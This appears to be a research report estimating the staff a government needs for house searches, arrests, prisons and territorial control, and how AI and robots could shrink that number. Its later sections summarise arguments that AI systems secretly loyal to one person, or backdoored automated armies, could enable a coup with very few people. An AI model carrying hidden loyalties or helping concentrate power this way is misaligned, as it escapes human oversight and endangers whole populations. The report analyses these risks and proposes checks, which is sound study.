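Suppose a house search takes ten people two hours. Four surround the building, four go in, and two keep the residents together and watch them. The four inside first check that nobody is hiding, then look for objects.

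A drone can watch the roof and the back door, which might free two of the people outside. Radar can detect movement behind some walls. Legged robots can climb stairs and open many doors, so one can go in first with a camera. In March 2024, police in Massachusetts sent a four-legged robot called Spot into a house where a gunman had barricaded himself. It checked the upper floors and found him in the basement, where he knocked it over and then shot it. The police used tear gas and arrested him. The robot may well have saved an officer's life, but the team still had to be there, along with a robot operator.

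Searching for hidden objects is slow because a pistol may be under a floorboard or a memory card in a jar of rice. The searcher has to move furniture, empty drawers, feel along seams and notice that one screw is newer than the others. A robot would need to handle thousands of unfamiliar objects with little help, and it would save labour only if it worked quickly enough that the guards outside did not have to wait all day.

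Better identification can lead to more house searches. Amnesty International describes Israeli raids in which soldiers enter Palestinian homes at night to record the layout and the residents, without suspecting any of them of a crime. A video from September 2021 shows soldiers lining up a family, including the children, outside their home and photographing them. The army appears to have used Blue Wolf, an app that made street checks faster, to collect such pictures, so the app also gave soldiers a reason to enter homes.

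### Making an arrest

To arrest someone, officers usually have to find the person, get close, take hold, bind their hands, search them for weapons, and walk or carry them to a vehicle. Cameras make finding the person much easier. If the person surrenders, a loudspeaker or a robot can also give the orders, as Ukrainian robots have done with Russian soldiers.

An arrest becomes much harder if the suspect resists. An adult who goes limp is 70 or 80 kilograms of awkward weight. One who fights keeps changing position, and whoever is holding on must use enough force to keep control without breaking an arm. Pressing a person face down can also stop them breathing, so officers have to notice whether the person is struggling to escape or to breathe. A Taser paralyses the muscles for about five seconds, during which somebody has to get the handcuffs on.

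Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, isn't strong enough to drag or carry an adult. The company says that Spot's arm can lift up to 11 kilograms and drag up to 25, about a third of an adult's weight, and that its battery lasts around 90 minutes. Humanoid robots are stronger. The production version of the company's Atlas, presented in January 2026, can lift about 50 kilograms, so two of them could in principle carry a person. But manufacturers measure these limits with loads that keep still. Controlling force safely against somebody who is fighting back is harder, and good performance with boxes in a factory isn't evidence that a robot can do it.

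Robots do have one advantage in an arrest. Officers sometimes shoot because they fear for their lives, whereas a robot's operator can wait. A robot can also make killing easier when arresting somebody is hard. In Dallas in 2016, police could not safely reach a gunman who had killed five officers, so they killed him with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot. That took fewer people than storming the building might have, but a government that wants to question suspects or put them on trial needs them alive.

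If robots could restrain people, arrests could take far fewer staff. Suppose one officer and three robots replaced a team of four officers, with one mechanic on duty for every six robots. Each team would then need one officer and half of a mechanic's time, or one and a half people instead of four. Until then, robots mostly help with the approach, and officers still have to cover the last few metres and restrain the suspect themselves.

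### Knowing whom to stop

Someone who sweats, avoids eye contact or turns back from a checkpoint may be guilty, or may only be afraid of armed men. To judge which, an experienced officer asks another question, looks at who else is in the car and considers recent events nearby, such as a shooting the day before. Software can use some of the same information, but a wrongly stopped person's explanation often depends on facts that are not in any database.

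British officers have caught problems that the gates do not check for. Neal saw a roving officer notice that pages were missing from the passport of a passenger who could have used the gates. At Glasgow, officers had found possible victims of modern slavery by closing the gates and speaking to every passenger on certain flights. After Britain opened the gates to Americans, Australians and five other nationalities in 2019, a draft Home Office report listed fewer refusals and fewer counter-terrorism referrals among the consequences. The gates may have let through people an officer would have stopped, or officers may have been stopping too many people before. Neal concluded that the Home Office needed to find out.

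People are unreliable judges too. One roving officer at Heathrow spoke to no passengers in 20 minutes and thought that spotting children travelling alone was somebody else's job. An activist told Goodfriend that the Blue Wolf software in Hebron had marked a 13-year-old girl as a threat on her way home from school, and that the army held her for five hours. A soldier could have corrected the software's mistake, but apparently none did.

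An officer who can recognise false tips can save more labour than a robot. Suppose the police receive 100 tips about hidden weapons and 20 are true. Searching every house with ten people for two hours takes 2,000 hours of labour. A robot that replaced two of the ten would cut this to 1,600. An officer who could discard half of the false tips, by knowing which informers had a grudge against a neighbour, would cut it to 1,200. Software might do some of this by comparing each tip with phone records or the informer's earlier tips, but it would do worse with a new informer or one who had learned what it checks.

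Bargaining can avoid a search. A village leader may hand over a suspect if the police let a funeral procession through or release somebody's son, so one conversation replaces a raid by ten people. A language model can translate that conversation and suggest terms. But the leader has to believe the police will keep their promise, which usually means dealing with an officer who has some authority and will still be there next month.

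### Can a ruler design the work away?

Searches and arrests are the clearest examples of Watling's point that some tasks need a minimum number of people. A counterargument is that a ruler could manage with a much smaller force without automating these tasks one by one. Closed districts would reduce the number of people to check, curfews would make anyone outdoors a suspect, and remote threats would make people obey without an officer at the door.

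The e-gates support part of this answer. Border officers once had to look at every traveller, which arguably required discretion. Britain automated much of the work by changing the task. It limited the gates to travellers of certain nationalities with chipped passports and sent everyone else to a desk. Watling's minimum still applies at the referrals desk, where most of Stansted's gate officers were, but only to a small share of the travellers.

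Closed districts have a weaker record. In 2015 the Israeli army declared most of H2 a closed military zone and admitted only registered Palestinian residents, but the zone still needed staffed checkpoints. If each of the 21 checkpoints had four soldiers on duty around the clock, and keeping one soldier on duty took five people, they would need 420 soldiers, about 12 for every 1,000 inhabitants. Some of these soldiers protect settlers, so a ruler with no settlers to guard might need fewer.

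In the early 1950s, the British in Malaya moved roughly half a million people into several hundred fenced villages, with curfews and searches at the gates to keep food from the guerrillas. These measures helped defeat the guerrillas, but the force still numbered 20 per 1,000 inhabitants in 1952. Today, fence sensors and gate cameras would reduce that number, but the searches for smuggled rice would be harder to automate, since a worker could hide it in a bicycle frame or under clothing.

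A curfew makes surveillance much easier while it lasts, because drone operators no longer have to distinguish rebels from other civilians. The government still has to send people to arrest those who break it, or shoot them from the air. The curfew also has to end each morning if the government wants people to work, and they then all reach the checkpoints at about the same time. If 10,000 workers have to pass within two hours and a search by hand takes one minute, searching one in ten of them would take eight or nine people, and searching all of them would take more than 80.

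Remote threats can replace some arrests. A government can order a suspect to report to a police station, and freeze the family's bank account until the suspect does. This should work well against people with a salary and a fixed address, but badly against people already in hiding. Threats also fail when people cannot do what the government demands, as with the sheikhs around Samawa who had lost control of their tribes.

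## Prisons and camps

An arrest takes a few hours, but the state then has to guard the prisoner for as long as it holds them. Norway employs more prison staff than it has prisoners, while El Salvador's best-known prison has one guard, soldier or riot officer for about every eight prisoners. Most of this difference comes from how the prisoners live, and little from machines. Singapore and South Korea have tried to automate guarding, but neither seems to employ fewer guards as a result. Governments that held people with very few guards made prisoners control one another or kept them in much worse conditions.

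### What custody takes each day

Guards count the prisoners several times a day, and a wrong count usually stops everything until they find the mistake. Feeding 10,000 people three times a day means cooking and carrying 30,000 meals. Prisoners also go to showers, exercise, work, visits, the clinic and court. Guards unlock doors for them, escort them and search them on the way back. Guards also search the cells for weapons and phones. Nurses hand out medicine and watch people swallow it. At any hour, guards may have to stop a fight, a suicide attempt or an escape.

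Machines can take over part of this work. Wristbands and cameras can count detainees, sensors can monitor the wall, and video links can replace trips to court. Suppose each of 10,000 detainees has one hearing a year, and each trip occupies three officers for four hours. Video hearings would then save 120,000 hours of staff time a year, the work of about 69 employees. *제2차 형의 집행 및 수용자의 처우에 관한 기본계획* (2026), the South Korean Ministry of Justice's five-year plan for the country's prisons, reports that the prisons now have rooms for video hearings. Remote visits more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, to 793,017.

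Searching a cell or breaking up a fight is about as hard to automate as searching a house or making an arrest, so the number of guards depends heavily on how often prisoners leave their cells.

### Prisoners per guard

The European figures below are for January 2025 and come from Aebi and Cocco's *SPACE I* (2026), a yearly survey for the Council of Europe. The American figure is for the 2024 financial year and comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Correctional Officer Staffing in Federal Prisons* (2026). Singapore's is for 2015 and comes from the Singapore Prison Service's *Inmate to Prison Staff Ratio* (2016). CECOT is a huge prison that El Salvador opened in 2023 for people it accuses of belonging to gangs. It held 14,532 people in June 2024, according to El Salvador Now's *CECOT is the only prison not overcrowded in El Salvador* (2024). DW's *Inside El Salvador's maximum security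 prison* lists its guards as about 1,000 prison officers, 600 soldiers and 250 riot police.

| System | Prisoners per employee | Prisoners per guard |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| European median | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| England and Wales | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Türkiye | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Singapore | 5.9 | not available |
| CECOT, El Salvador | not available | 7.9 |
| US federal prisons | not available | 10.2 |

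Staffing figures vary partly because countries count different employees. The figure for England and Wales looks high because about 40 percent of the employees it counts work outside the prisons. Türkiye's figure leaves out the gendarmes who guard the outside of its prisons. The American figure covers only correctional officers, although federal prisons also use cooks, teachers and nurses as guards when they are short of officers.

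It is unclear whether CECOT's 1,850 guards are all the guards it employs or only those on duty. Assuming it takes five employees to keep one post filled, a total of 1,850 would mean one guard on duty for every 39 prisoners. If 1,850 are on duty, the prison employs more than 9,000 guards, or one for every 1.6 prisoners, which is better staffing than in the median European system.

The rest of the difference is mostly real. A third of Norway's prison employees are not guards, and many of them run workshops and other activities. At CECOT, prisoners leave their cells only for exercise and video court hearings.

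None of these ratios shows how many guards a prison needs. In 2024, US federal prisons had 15,576 officers for 20,446 authorised positions, and filling them all would have lowered the ratio to 7.8 prisoners per officer. But the authorised number may not match what prisons need either, because the prison service calculates it when a prison opens and seldom revises it. In 2017 the service abolished 1,058 officer positions because they were vacant, without checking whether the prisons needed them. Senior managers told the Justice Department's inspector general that they did not know whether their staffing target was too high or too low.

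Guarding prisoners can take up a large part of a security force when a government locks up many people. El Salvador holds about 18 prisoners for every 1,000 inhabitants. It would need 15 guards per 1,000 inhabitants at Norway's ratio of guards to prisoners, but fewer than 2 at the American ratio. The higher figure is three-quarters of the 20 per 1,000 that military planners once recommended for an entire force.

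### Guards for 10,000 detainees

A ratio of one guard to ten prisoners can count everyone employed or only the guards on duty. The table assumes five employees for each post, so the same ratio implies five times as many employees if it counts only guards on duty.

| Guards to detainees | Employed, if the ratio counts everyone employed | On duty, in that case | Employed, if the ratio counts only those on duty |
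|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3,333 | 667 | 16,667 |
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 1 to 30 | 333 | 67 | 1,667 |

For 100,000 detainees, every figure is ten times as large. The figures count only guards. Based on the European medians, there are roughly 0.6 other employees per guard, and including them would raise the first column to about 5,300, 1,600 and 530.

In one week of June 2017, officials in Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to internment camps. If the camps employed one guard for every ten detainees, holding these people would have required almost 1,600 guards. The camps held people for at least a year, so a full year of detentions at that rate would have required more than 80,000 guards, though that week may have been exceptional. Visiting suspects took far less labour than guarding them in the camps afterwards.

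Suppose a prison has one guard for every ten detainees, and 200 of its 1,000 guards are on duty at a time. Of those 200, 70 stand in towers and along the fence, 30 watch screens, and 100 work in the cell blocks, escort prisoners or wait in reserve. If sensors and software let 20 people do the work of the 100 on the perimeter and at the screens, the prison needs 80 fewer posts, or 400 fewer guards at five per post, not counting any technicians it hires. To reach one guard for every 30 detainees, it would also have to cut the cell-block, escort and reserve posts by just over half, and machines can do much less of that work.

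### Robot guards and cameras that raise alarms

South Korean researchers built three robots for a month-long trial at a jail in Pohang in 2012, according to Correctional News' *Robots Serve as Wardens in South Korea*. The robots, about 1.5 metres tall, were meant to patrol the corridors at night and look for violence or suicide attempts. Guards could talk to prisoners through them. The trial was under way by April (Yirka 2012, *Robot guards being tested in South Korea*). A robot that found trouble could only call a human guard. Prison authorities hoped to reduce labour costs eventually, according to Digital Trends. No evaluation of the trial, or count of guards before and after it, appears to be public.

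The robots don't seem to have led to anything larger. The justice ministry admits in its plan that most of the core high-tech projects in the previous one, for 2021 to 2025, stopped or went on hold. It lists a chronic staff shortage among its main problems and wants more people on the front line. Software to analyse camera pictures is due from 2026. Lee Hong-yeon, who runs the prison service, said in The Korea Times' *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (2026) that AI would give officers information and leave the judgement to them.

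Soh Wai Wah, then Singapore's commissioner of prisons, spoke of "a prison without guards" in GovInsider's *Singapore wants a prison without guards*, but he called the phrase deliberately provocative and had no plan to cut staff. Officers would spend their time on rehabilitation instead of patrols. A later commissioner, Desmond Chin, linked the programme to the country's shrinking workforce in an interview with Justice Trends. Singapore had 7.5 prisoners per staff member in 2006 and 5.9 in 2015, so the number of staff per prisoner had risen before the programme became official strategy. The prison service does not appear to have said how many posts the technology has since removed.

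Its newest machine is a patrol robot called PROTECT, which Singapore Prison Service (2026) presented in September and which is still being tested. It follows set routes, steers around obstacles and sends live video to a control room. If prisoners ignore an order, an officer there can make it emit a loud noise, flash a light or spray an irritant. That goes further than the Pohang robots, because it may end some fights before anyone enters. Officers still have to go in afterwards to treat the injured and lock people up, so the robot probably makes the response safer without making the team much smaller.

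Yancheng Prison, near Beijing, was fitting its cells with cameras and sensors in 2019. The software was meant to track each prisoner all day and report unusual behaviour. Staff numbers before and after do not appear to be public either, but the effect on staffing would depend on how often the software raised an alarm. If two officers spent 15 minutes on each alarm in a prison of 10,000, one alarm a day for every 100 prisoners would occupy about ten employees, and one a day for every prisoner would occupy more than 1,000, which is the entire guard force at a ratio of one guard to ten prisoners.

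### Prisoners who control prisoners

The SS, which ran Nazi Germany's concentration camps, gave much of the guards' work to prisoners. A camp elder answered to the SS for the whole camp, a block elder answered for each barracks, and kapos drove the work gangs. These prisoners counted the others for roll call, handed out the food and beat those who worked too slowly. In return they got better food and sleeping quarters. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told German generals in June 1944 that kapos obeyed because they feared the other prisoners. If the SS was dissatisfied with a kapo, he said, the man went back to sleeping among them, and he knew they would beat him to death on the first night.

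In January 1945 about 40,000 guards held about 700,000 prisoners in the Nazi concentration camps, or one guard for every 17 or 18 prisoners. Auschwitz had about 3,300 SS staff for roughly 135,000 prisoners in the summer of 1944, or one for every 41. Both ratios count everyone employed. Soviet labour camps had roughly one armed guard for every 10 to 15 prisoners shortly before the German invasion of 1941. The Soviet camps tied food to output, so members of a work brigade pushed one another to work harder. In the early 1930s they also used some prisoners as armed guards.

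The low ratios leave out the prisoners who helped run the camps. If one prisoner in 20 at Auschwitz held a post, there were 6,750 of these functionaries, twice as many as the SS. They were less reliable than paid guards. At Buchenwald, communist prisoners took over many of the posts and used them to protect comrades and build an underground organisation.

Among the prisons and camps described here, the lowest ratios went with the highest death rates. The Germans murdered about 1.1 million people at Auschwitz, most of them in gas chambers soon after they arrived. About a quarter of the prisoners in Soviet labour camps died in 1942, mainly of hunger, disease and overwork. The killing at Auschwitz was policy, and the war had cut Soviet food supplies, so a shortage of guards did not cause these deaths. But starving people are too weak to run or fight, and a government that does not care whether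 prisoners live can do without most of the staff who would otherwise feed, treat and protect them.

Ordinary prisons with fewer staff do not reliably have more deaths. Aebi and Cocco place Norway's prison suicide rate in 2024 more than 25 percent above the European median, and Türkiye's more than 25 percent below it.

### Saving guards by worsening conditions

A prison can also manage with fewer guards by doing less for its prisoners. At Anyang Prison, south of Seoul, rooms meant for 9 people have at times held up to 20, according to the South Korean Ministry of Justice's *법무부장관, 안양교도소에서 '제2차 교정시설 현장 진단' 실시* (2026). An officer on a corridor of rooms this crowded guards about twice as many prisoners behind the same number of doors. Keeping everyone locked in reduces the need for guards even further, because there is nobody to escort and fewer people to search.

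When US federal prisons run short of officers, they lock prisoners in their cells and sometimes cancel all education and treatment for the day. Raskin and McBath (2026), two members of Congress, wrote that such lockdowns had raised tension and violence and restricted medical care. According to ASIS International, prison staff blamed a surge in violence in 2007 and 2008 on too few staff, overcrowding and gang rivalries. A prison that uses lockdowns to manage with fewer guards may therefore need some of those guards back to control riots.

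CECOT has such a squad permanently, since soldiers and riot police make up nearly half of its guard force. It also relies on fear. CNN (2024) saw prisoners take off their shirts at once on an officer's order, and reported that serious offences led to solitary confinement in cement cells. Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran group Cristosal interviewed Venezuelans who had been held there, and all of them described serious abuse almost every day. Both groups concluded that the beatings were systematic and meant to subjugate. Such terror probably reduces the number of guards each cell block needs, but it requires officers who are willing to inflict it.

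### Tags and house arrest

House arrest saves most of the labour of custody because prisoners live at home and feed themselves. An electronic ankle tag either signals to a box in the home or reports its position by satellite. A monitoring centre receives an alarm if the wearer leaves during a curfew, cuts the strap or lets the battery run down. An operator usually telephones first. If the call does not resolve the alarm, a probation officer or the police have to find the person.

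Guidelines from the American Probation and Parole Association suggest about 20 people per officer for the closest supervision and 50 for people at moderate to high risk. Supervising 10,000 people would therefore take 200 to 500 officers. If each tag also raises one alarm a month, each alarm takes an operator ten minutes, and one in five requires two officers for an hour, answering the alarms would take about 40 more employees. The total of 240 to 540 is about a quarter to just over half of the 1,000 guards a prison would employ at one guard per ten prisoners.

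The saving would be smaller for political prisoners. A tag shows where people are, but it does not stop them from talking to visitors or organising a strike by phone, so the government would also have to monitor their conversations. Tags also give the government little protection during an uprising. If thousands of people cut them off within an hour, the police could not chase them all, whereas prison walls would still confine them. Even in quiet times, many people keep their tags on only because they would otherwise go to prison, so the government still has to staff some prisons.

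## Estimates of the smallest staff that could hold a state

Published estimates of how few people could hold a country range from one person to more than a million. Some count the people needed to seize power, and others count those needed to keep it. They also differ in whether they assume machines will do physical work such as searching houses, guarding prisoners and repairing other machines. For an imagined country of 30 million, the calculation below gives about 245,000 people with today's machines and 140,000 if each operator could run many more of them. If robots could do physical work too, the total would fall to between 10,000 and 73,000.

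### Seizing power and keeping it

Very small groups have overthrown governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, gives three African examples. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew the president in the 1960s, 60 did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Other coups have succeeded with a few battalions (usually several hundred soldiers each) because the rest of the army did not intervene.

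Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so in a coup most of them side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters mainly have to convince the others that the outcome is already settled. If they succeed, they take over the existing army, police force and civil service. Ten soldiers could take Ghana's government, but thousands of other people then had to keep working for it.

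The people whose help military rulers need can also stop cooperating. Davidson mentions another Ghanaian case, in which military rulers became so unpopular throughout society that they handed power back. He thinks very powerful AI could change this by replacing those people.

Venezuela shows the same difference in a foreign intervention. On 3 January 2026, US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas, and President Trump said his administration would "run Venezuela". But the raid left Maduro's regime largely intact, according to American Affairs. 19FortyFive's *What a U.S. Invasion of Venezuela Would Really Take*, written before the raid, estimated that an invasion would take at least 50,000 American troops and lead to a costly occupation. Ma's *Deploying U.S. troops in Venezuela could become a ‘force protection nightmare’* (2026) reported a retired colonel's warning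 about a possible insurgency.

In the opinion piece *Simple Math Should Discourage Superpower Imperialism*, Kagy (2026) estimates that occupying a country of about Venezuela's size would take 600,000 to 750,000 troops, at least twelve times the invasion force. The estimate applies the familiar ratio of 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 inhabitants to a population of 30 million. Kagy then adds support staff and administrators to reach more than a million, but this counts many people twice, because historical force densities already include support staff. Kagy also supposes that 1 percent of the population, or 300,000 people, might resist. Under the old rule of ten troops per insurgent, the occupier would then need 3 million troops, four to five times the first estimate.

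Venezuela's own rulers have used a large force too. Since 2013 they have promoted 2,118 officers to general or admiral, about 1.3 percent of the armed forces, according to The Loop's *Trump's strategy for Venezuela must include civil-military relations*. That implies roughly 160,000 military personnel. A civilian militia adds 200,000 to 300,000, which brings the density to 12 to 15 per 1,000 residents, excluding police, though many of the militia are presumably part-timers. The militia also serves as a counterweight to the army, and a counter-intelligence agency looks for disloyal officers. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines might not need the counterweight, but someone would still have to watch the people who control the machines.

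### Could one person rule?

Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country and keep it. The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. AI systems outperform the best human experts in fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attack.
2. They can also do physical work, by controlling robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers.
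3. One person or a small group controls them. The systems may obey that person openly or in secret, or nobody else may have access to anything as capable.
4. In most of the scenarios, the army or government has already put such systems in place of people.

Under these conditions, a leader could stage a coup without winning over any soldiers. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail afterwards because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped with the coup. The report says that all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

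If robots can replace every soldier and worker, as the second premise assumes, a ruler needs no people for any job. Forethought's analysis is about coups, so it gives no estimate for the intermediate case, in which machines can do most of the fighting and surveillance but still need mechanics, and prisons still need guards. That case matters most for the size of a security force in the near future.

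*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that dictators could replace their supporters with drones and robots built for total loyalty. It also points out that somebody else could take over an automated army through a hidden backdoor, an insider or a cyber attack. Having very few staff therefore lowers a ruler's risk of mutiny but raises the risk of hacking. To guard against hackers, the ruler needs either trusted engineers or AI systems that the ruler trusts without being able to check.

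Two of Davidson's numbers concern only the seizure of power. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a plotter could win if 10 percent of a fully automated army were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent stood aside in a constitutional crisis. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises another of Davidson's arguments as saying that history suggests 10,000 obedient military drones might be enough to seize power.

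Neither number is an estimate of how many people it would take. At three people per drone, as in Ukrainian crews, 10,000 drones would need 30,000 people. At about 13 machines per person, the ratio in DARPA's final swarm exercise, the plotters would need about 770 people on duty. Even that is more people than carried out any of the three African coups, and a plot that large would be hard to keep secret. The number of people needed approaches one only if the drones also load, launch and repair themselves.

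### Microsoft plus Boeing

An older attempt to count the staff of a robot army directly comes from the discussion under *Near-Term Risk*, a post from around 2013 on the forum LessWrong. The post was about a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez, who had warned that machines able to kill without a human decision would threaten democracy. One participant asked what share of Americans would have to help a tyrant build such machines.

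The participant assumed that the project would take as many programmers as Microsoft had employees and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had:

**(97,811 + 171,700) / 120,022,084 = 0.22 percent**

The denominator is the number of Americans fit for military service. The participant doubled the result to 0.44 percent to allow for maintenance and logistics. The participant then rounded this to one person in 200 and asked whether that many people might be willing to work for a tyrant.

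A critic replied that the denominator was wrong because most people fit for service are not soldiers, and suggested that 5 percent would be closer. If the denominator is the roughly 1.4 million Americans then on active duty, the share is 19 percent before the staff is doubled. The participant answered that all 120 million might take up arms against a tyrant. That is a reasonable way to count possible opponents, but it doesn't show how many people would run the machines. The doubled staff of about 540,000 is a more useful figure, equal to 1.7 per 1,000 Americans, slightly above the ratio in British India around 1930.

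Another critic objected to the cost, calculating that one person in 200 would be 1.5 million people, who would cost $150 billion a year at Microsoft's average salary. But this critic counted the whole population instead of only those fit for service. One in 200 of those is 540,000 people, who would cost $54 billion a year at the same salary, which the US government could afford.

The estimate is much weaker on maintenance and logistics. As one participant pointed out in a reply, a robot that decides for itself when to shoot still needs people to fuel it, arm it and move it to the right place. The doubling allows about 270,000 people for all of this. If one mechanic had to be on duty for every six robots, these 270,000 people could look after about 320,000 robots, or one for every thousand Americans. The same participant later asked how long it would take to build 100 million robots, which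 would need 83 million mechanics at that ratio.

The participant also suggested that a tyrant who already had some robots could use them to force the mechanics to work. A critic asked how this would differ from doing the same with rifles. A ruler who sent one base's drones to threaten the next base's crews would be starting a civil war inside the army. This is a good objection as long as each base needs its own crew, but it is weaker if a small loyal group can run many machines alone.

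Microsoft and Boeing are also doubtful models, since many of their employees do work that would have nothing to do with a robot army. More importantly, their headcounts include the people who design and build their products, while a government can buy its robots from abroad without employing the people who build them.

### A country of 30 million

This report's own illustration, whose inputs are assumptions, applies historical force densities to a country of 30 million people. The old planning rule of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants gives a force of 600,000, and the US Constabulary's ratio in occupied Germany, 2.2 per 1,000, gives 66,000. Friedman's finding that numbers have only a small effect on success suggests that 600,000 is not a minimum. The lower figure comes from a defeated country that hardly resisted.

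Suppose a government rules its own country, faces some organised opposition, wants to keep the economy running and holds 100,000 prisoners. Without machines, its tasks together require an average of 40,000 people on duty over the week. With a relief factor of 5 and 0.5 support staff per front-line worker, it employs 300,000 people, or 10 per 1,000 inhabitants, about the same density as in East Germany.

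| People on duty | No machines | Today's machines | High fan-out | Robots do physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding opponents | 4,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Guarding sites and borders | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Patrols, checkpoints and searches | 14,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Arrests, crowds and armed groups | 10,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 700 |
| Detention | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
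| Total on duty | 40,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 |
| Support staff per worker | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | depends on the robots |
| Headcount | 300,000 | 245,000 | 140,000 | 10,000 to 73,000 |
| Per 1,000 inhabitants | 10 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 0.3 to 2.4 |

Today's machines save the most staff in watching and guarding, where software and sensors can do much of the routine work. They save fewer in other tasks because people still search, arrest and respond. They save none in detention, since neither Singapore nor South Korea seems to have reduced its guards by automating prisons. The number of people on duty falls by 30 percent, but total staff falls by only 18 percent because the machines need more support staff.

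In the high fan-out case, one operator can run dozens of cameras, drones or patrol robots, but people still make arrests and run prisons. The number on duty halves again, to 14,000, of whom 12,000 work in patrols and searches, arrests and crowd control, or prisons.

Once robots can do physical work, the number of support staff depends on how many robots there are rather than on how many people work beside them. In this estimate, robots fill 38,000 of the original 40,000 places, and people fill the other 2,000 as supervisors. If each robot place takes two robots, so that one can charge or wait for repair, the force has 76,000 robots, or 38 for each supervisor on duty. This is close to Waymo's 43 cars per remote assistant. With a relief factor of 5, the government employs 10,000 supervisors. If people also repair the robots, with one mechanic on duty for every six robots, it needs another 63,000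 employees.

The next table starts from the high fan-out case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Headcount |
|---|---|
| None | 140,000 |
| Watching and guarding take half as many people | 130,000 |
| Support ratio falls to 0.5 | 105,000 |
| Support ratio rises to 2.0 | 210,000 |
| 540,000 prisoners, the same share of the population as in El Salvador | 228,000 |
| Patrols, searches, arrests and crowds take twice as many people | 240,000 |
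| Robots do physical work, people repair them | 73,000 |
| Robots do physical work and all repairs | 10,000 |

The total depends most on whether robots can do physical work, including their own repairs. If they can, the headcount falls by a factor of 14, while none of the other changes even doubles or halves it. A further increase in fan-out has the smallest effect, because few of the remaining employees are operators by then. The number of people the ruler decides to lock up affects the total much more than that increase does.

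The headcounts in the first table depend on the assumption that 40,000 people are on duty. Starting with 80,000 and keeping the same proportions would double every headcount, but the percentages saved would stay the same.

### Who looks after the machines

Sceptics doubt the low totals because complicated machines need so many people to support them. Watling gives an example from Ukraine in June 2022, when a reconnaissance unit wanted to fly one camera drone over some Russian positions. The drone was autonomous, but the task took a convoy of vehicles and eight people, including an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. They had to set up communications equipment in no-man's land and stay there for several hours. Other specialists surveyed radio signals to plan the route, and analysts interpreted the pictures. Watling adds that a handful of people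 can direct a large air defence network of sensors and weapons, but it takes many more to keep the network connected.

A police force at home can usually launch a drone from a station yard, so it could do without some of the eight people Watling counts, but it would still need the technician. In the high fan-out case, the 140,000 employees are split evenly between support and front-line work, so the sceptics' argument about support staff applies to half the jobs.

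Forethought's premises cover all kinds of work, so they also apply to support staff. AI that outperforms the best experts could analyse pictures, fix software and plan supplies, and capable robots could change tyres and load ammunition. If half of the support work in the high fan-out case were desk work and AI did all of it, the headcount would fall from 140,000 to 105,000 without any progress in robotics. Some of this automation is already plausible, since AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

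Repairs may also be easier to automate than arrests. A broken robot lies still, every robot of one model has the same parts, and the manufacturer can design those parts for quick replacement. A suspect may struggle, and every house is different. A robot that could restrain a suspect and search a house could therefore probably replace another robot's motor. If robots ever become good enough to make arrests, people will probably not do most of the repairs for long, so the number is unlikely to settle at 73,000.

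Robots are far from reliable enough to work as prison guards. Vision of Humanity reported in 2026 that Stanford researchers had found that AI-controlled robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks. A prison could not use a guard that failed even one time in ten, because a guard's failures do more harm than failures at a task like folding towels.

The cost of robots matters as well. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Filling one post for all 8,760 hours of the year would cost about $158,000 at $18 an hour and $8,760 at $1. Filling it with five guards on $10,000 a year each would cost $50,000. At $18 an hour, a ruler in a poor country would save money by employing people, but might pay extra for robots because they cannot mutiny.

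### What else changes the number

A foreign occupier would need more people than the imagined home government. At the densities Williams found for an even chance of success, a domestic government would need about 357,000 people to control a population of 30 million, and a foreign one would need about 759,000. Because the occupier also has to rotate its soldiers, automation reduces the number of people it needs by more, but it starts from a much higher number.

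The size of the reserve depends on how much the population resists. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI can make the Communist Party less reliant on human police, but that people remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship. Kulveit and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced system might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. If they are right, a ruler could keep a much smaller reserve, but would have to cut it before finding out whether the predictions held in a real crisis, and a single failure could end the regime.

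Opponents can use machines too. Kagy argues that modern technology makes occupation harder overall, because cheap drones and encrypted messages help insurgents more than they help the occupier. This seems too sweeping, since Haiti's gangs made little use of drones against a government that had them, and Ukraine's drones depend on a large state and foreign money. Still, a government whose opponents could attack its robots cheaply would need more spare robots and more people or machines to repair them.

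As in British India, collaborators let a government employ fewer people without reducing the number it depends on. If the imagined government had 100,000 unpaid informers and village guards, it might employ far fewer than 245,000 people, but it would still depend on those 100,000 as well.

Outside suppliers have a similar effect. A government that imports its robots and pays foreign companies to maintain the software could keep most of the technical staff off its payroll. It would then depend on those companies, which could refuse to send parts or updates. To make use of this kind of dependence, Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent providers and that autonomous weapons have an off-switch under human control. It also suggests putting lower-ranking officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that nobody could command a large group without their help.

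Such a rule would preserve most of the saving in staff. If no officer could command more than 100 robots, the 76,000 in the example would need 760 officers. The ruler would have to keep several hundred people loyal, which is a weaker check than an army of 100,000 but much better than none. By Davidson's estimate of 10 percent, though, a plotter might need only 76 officers, provided that the others stood aside.

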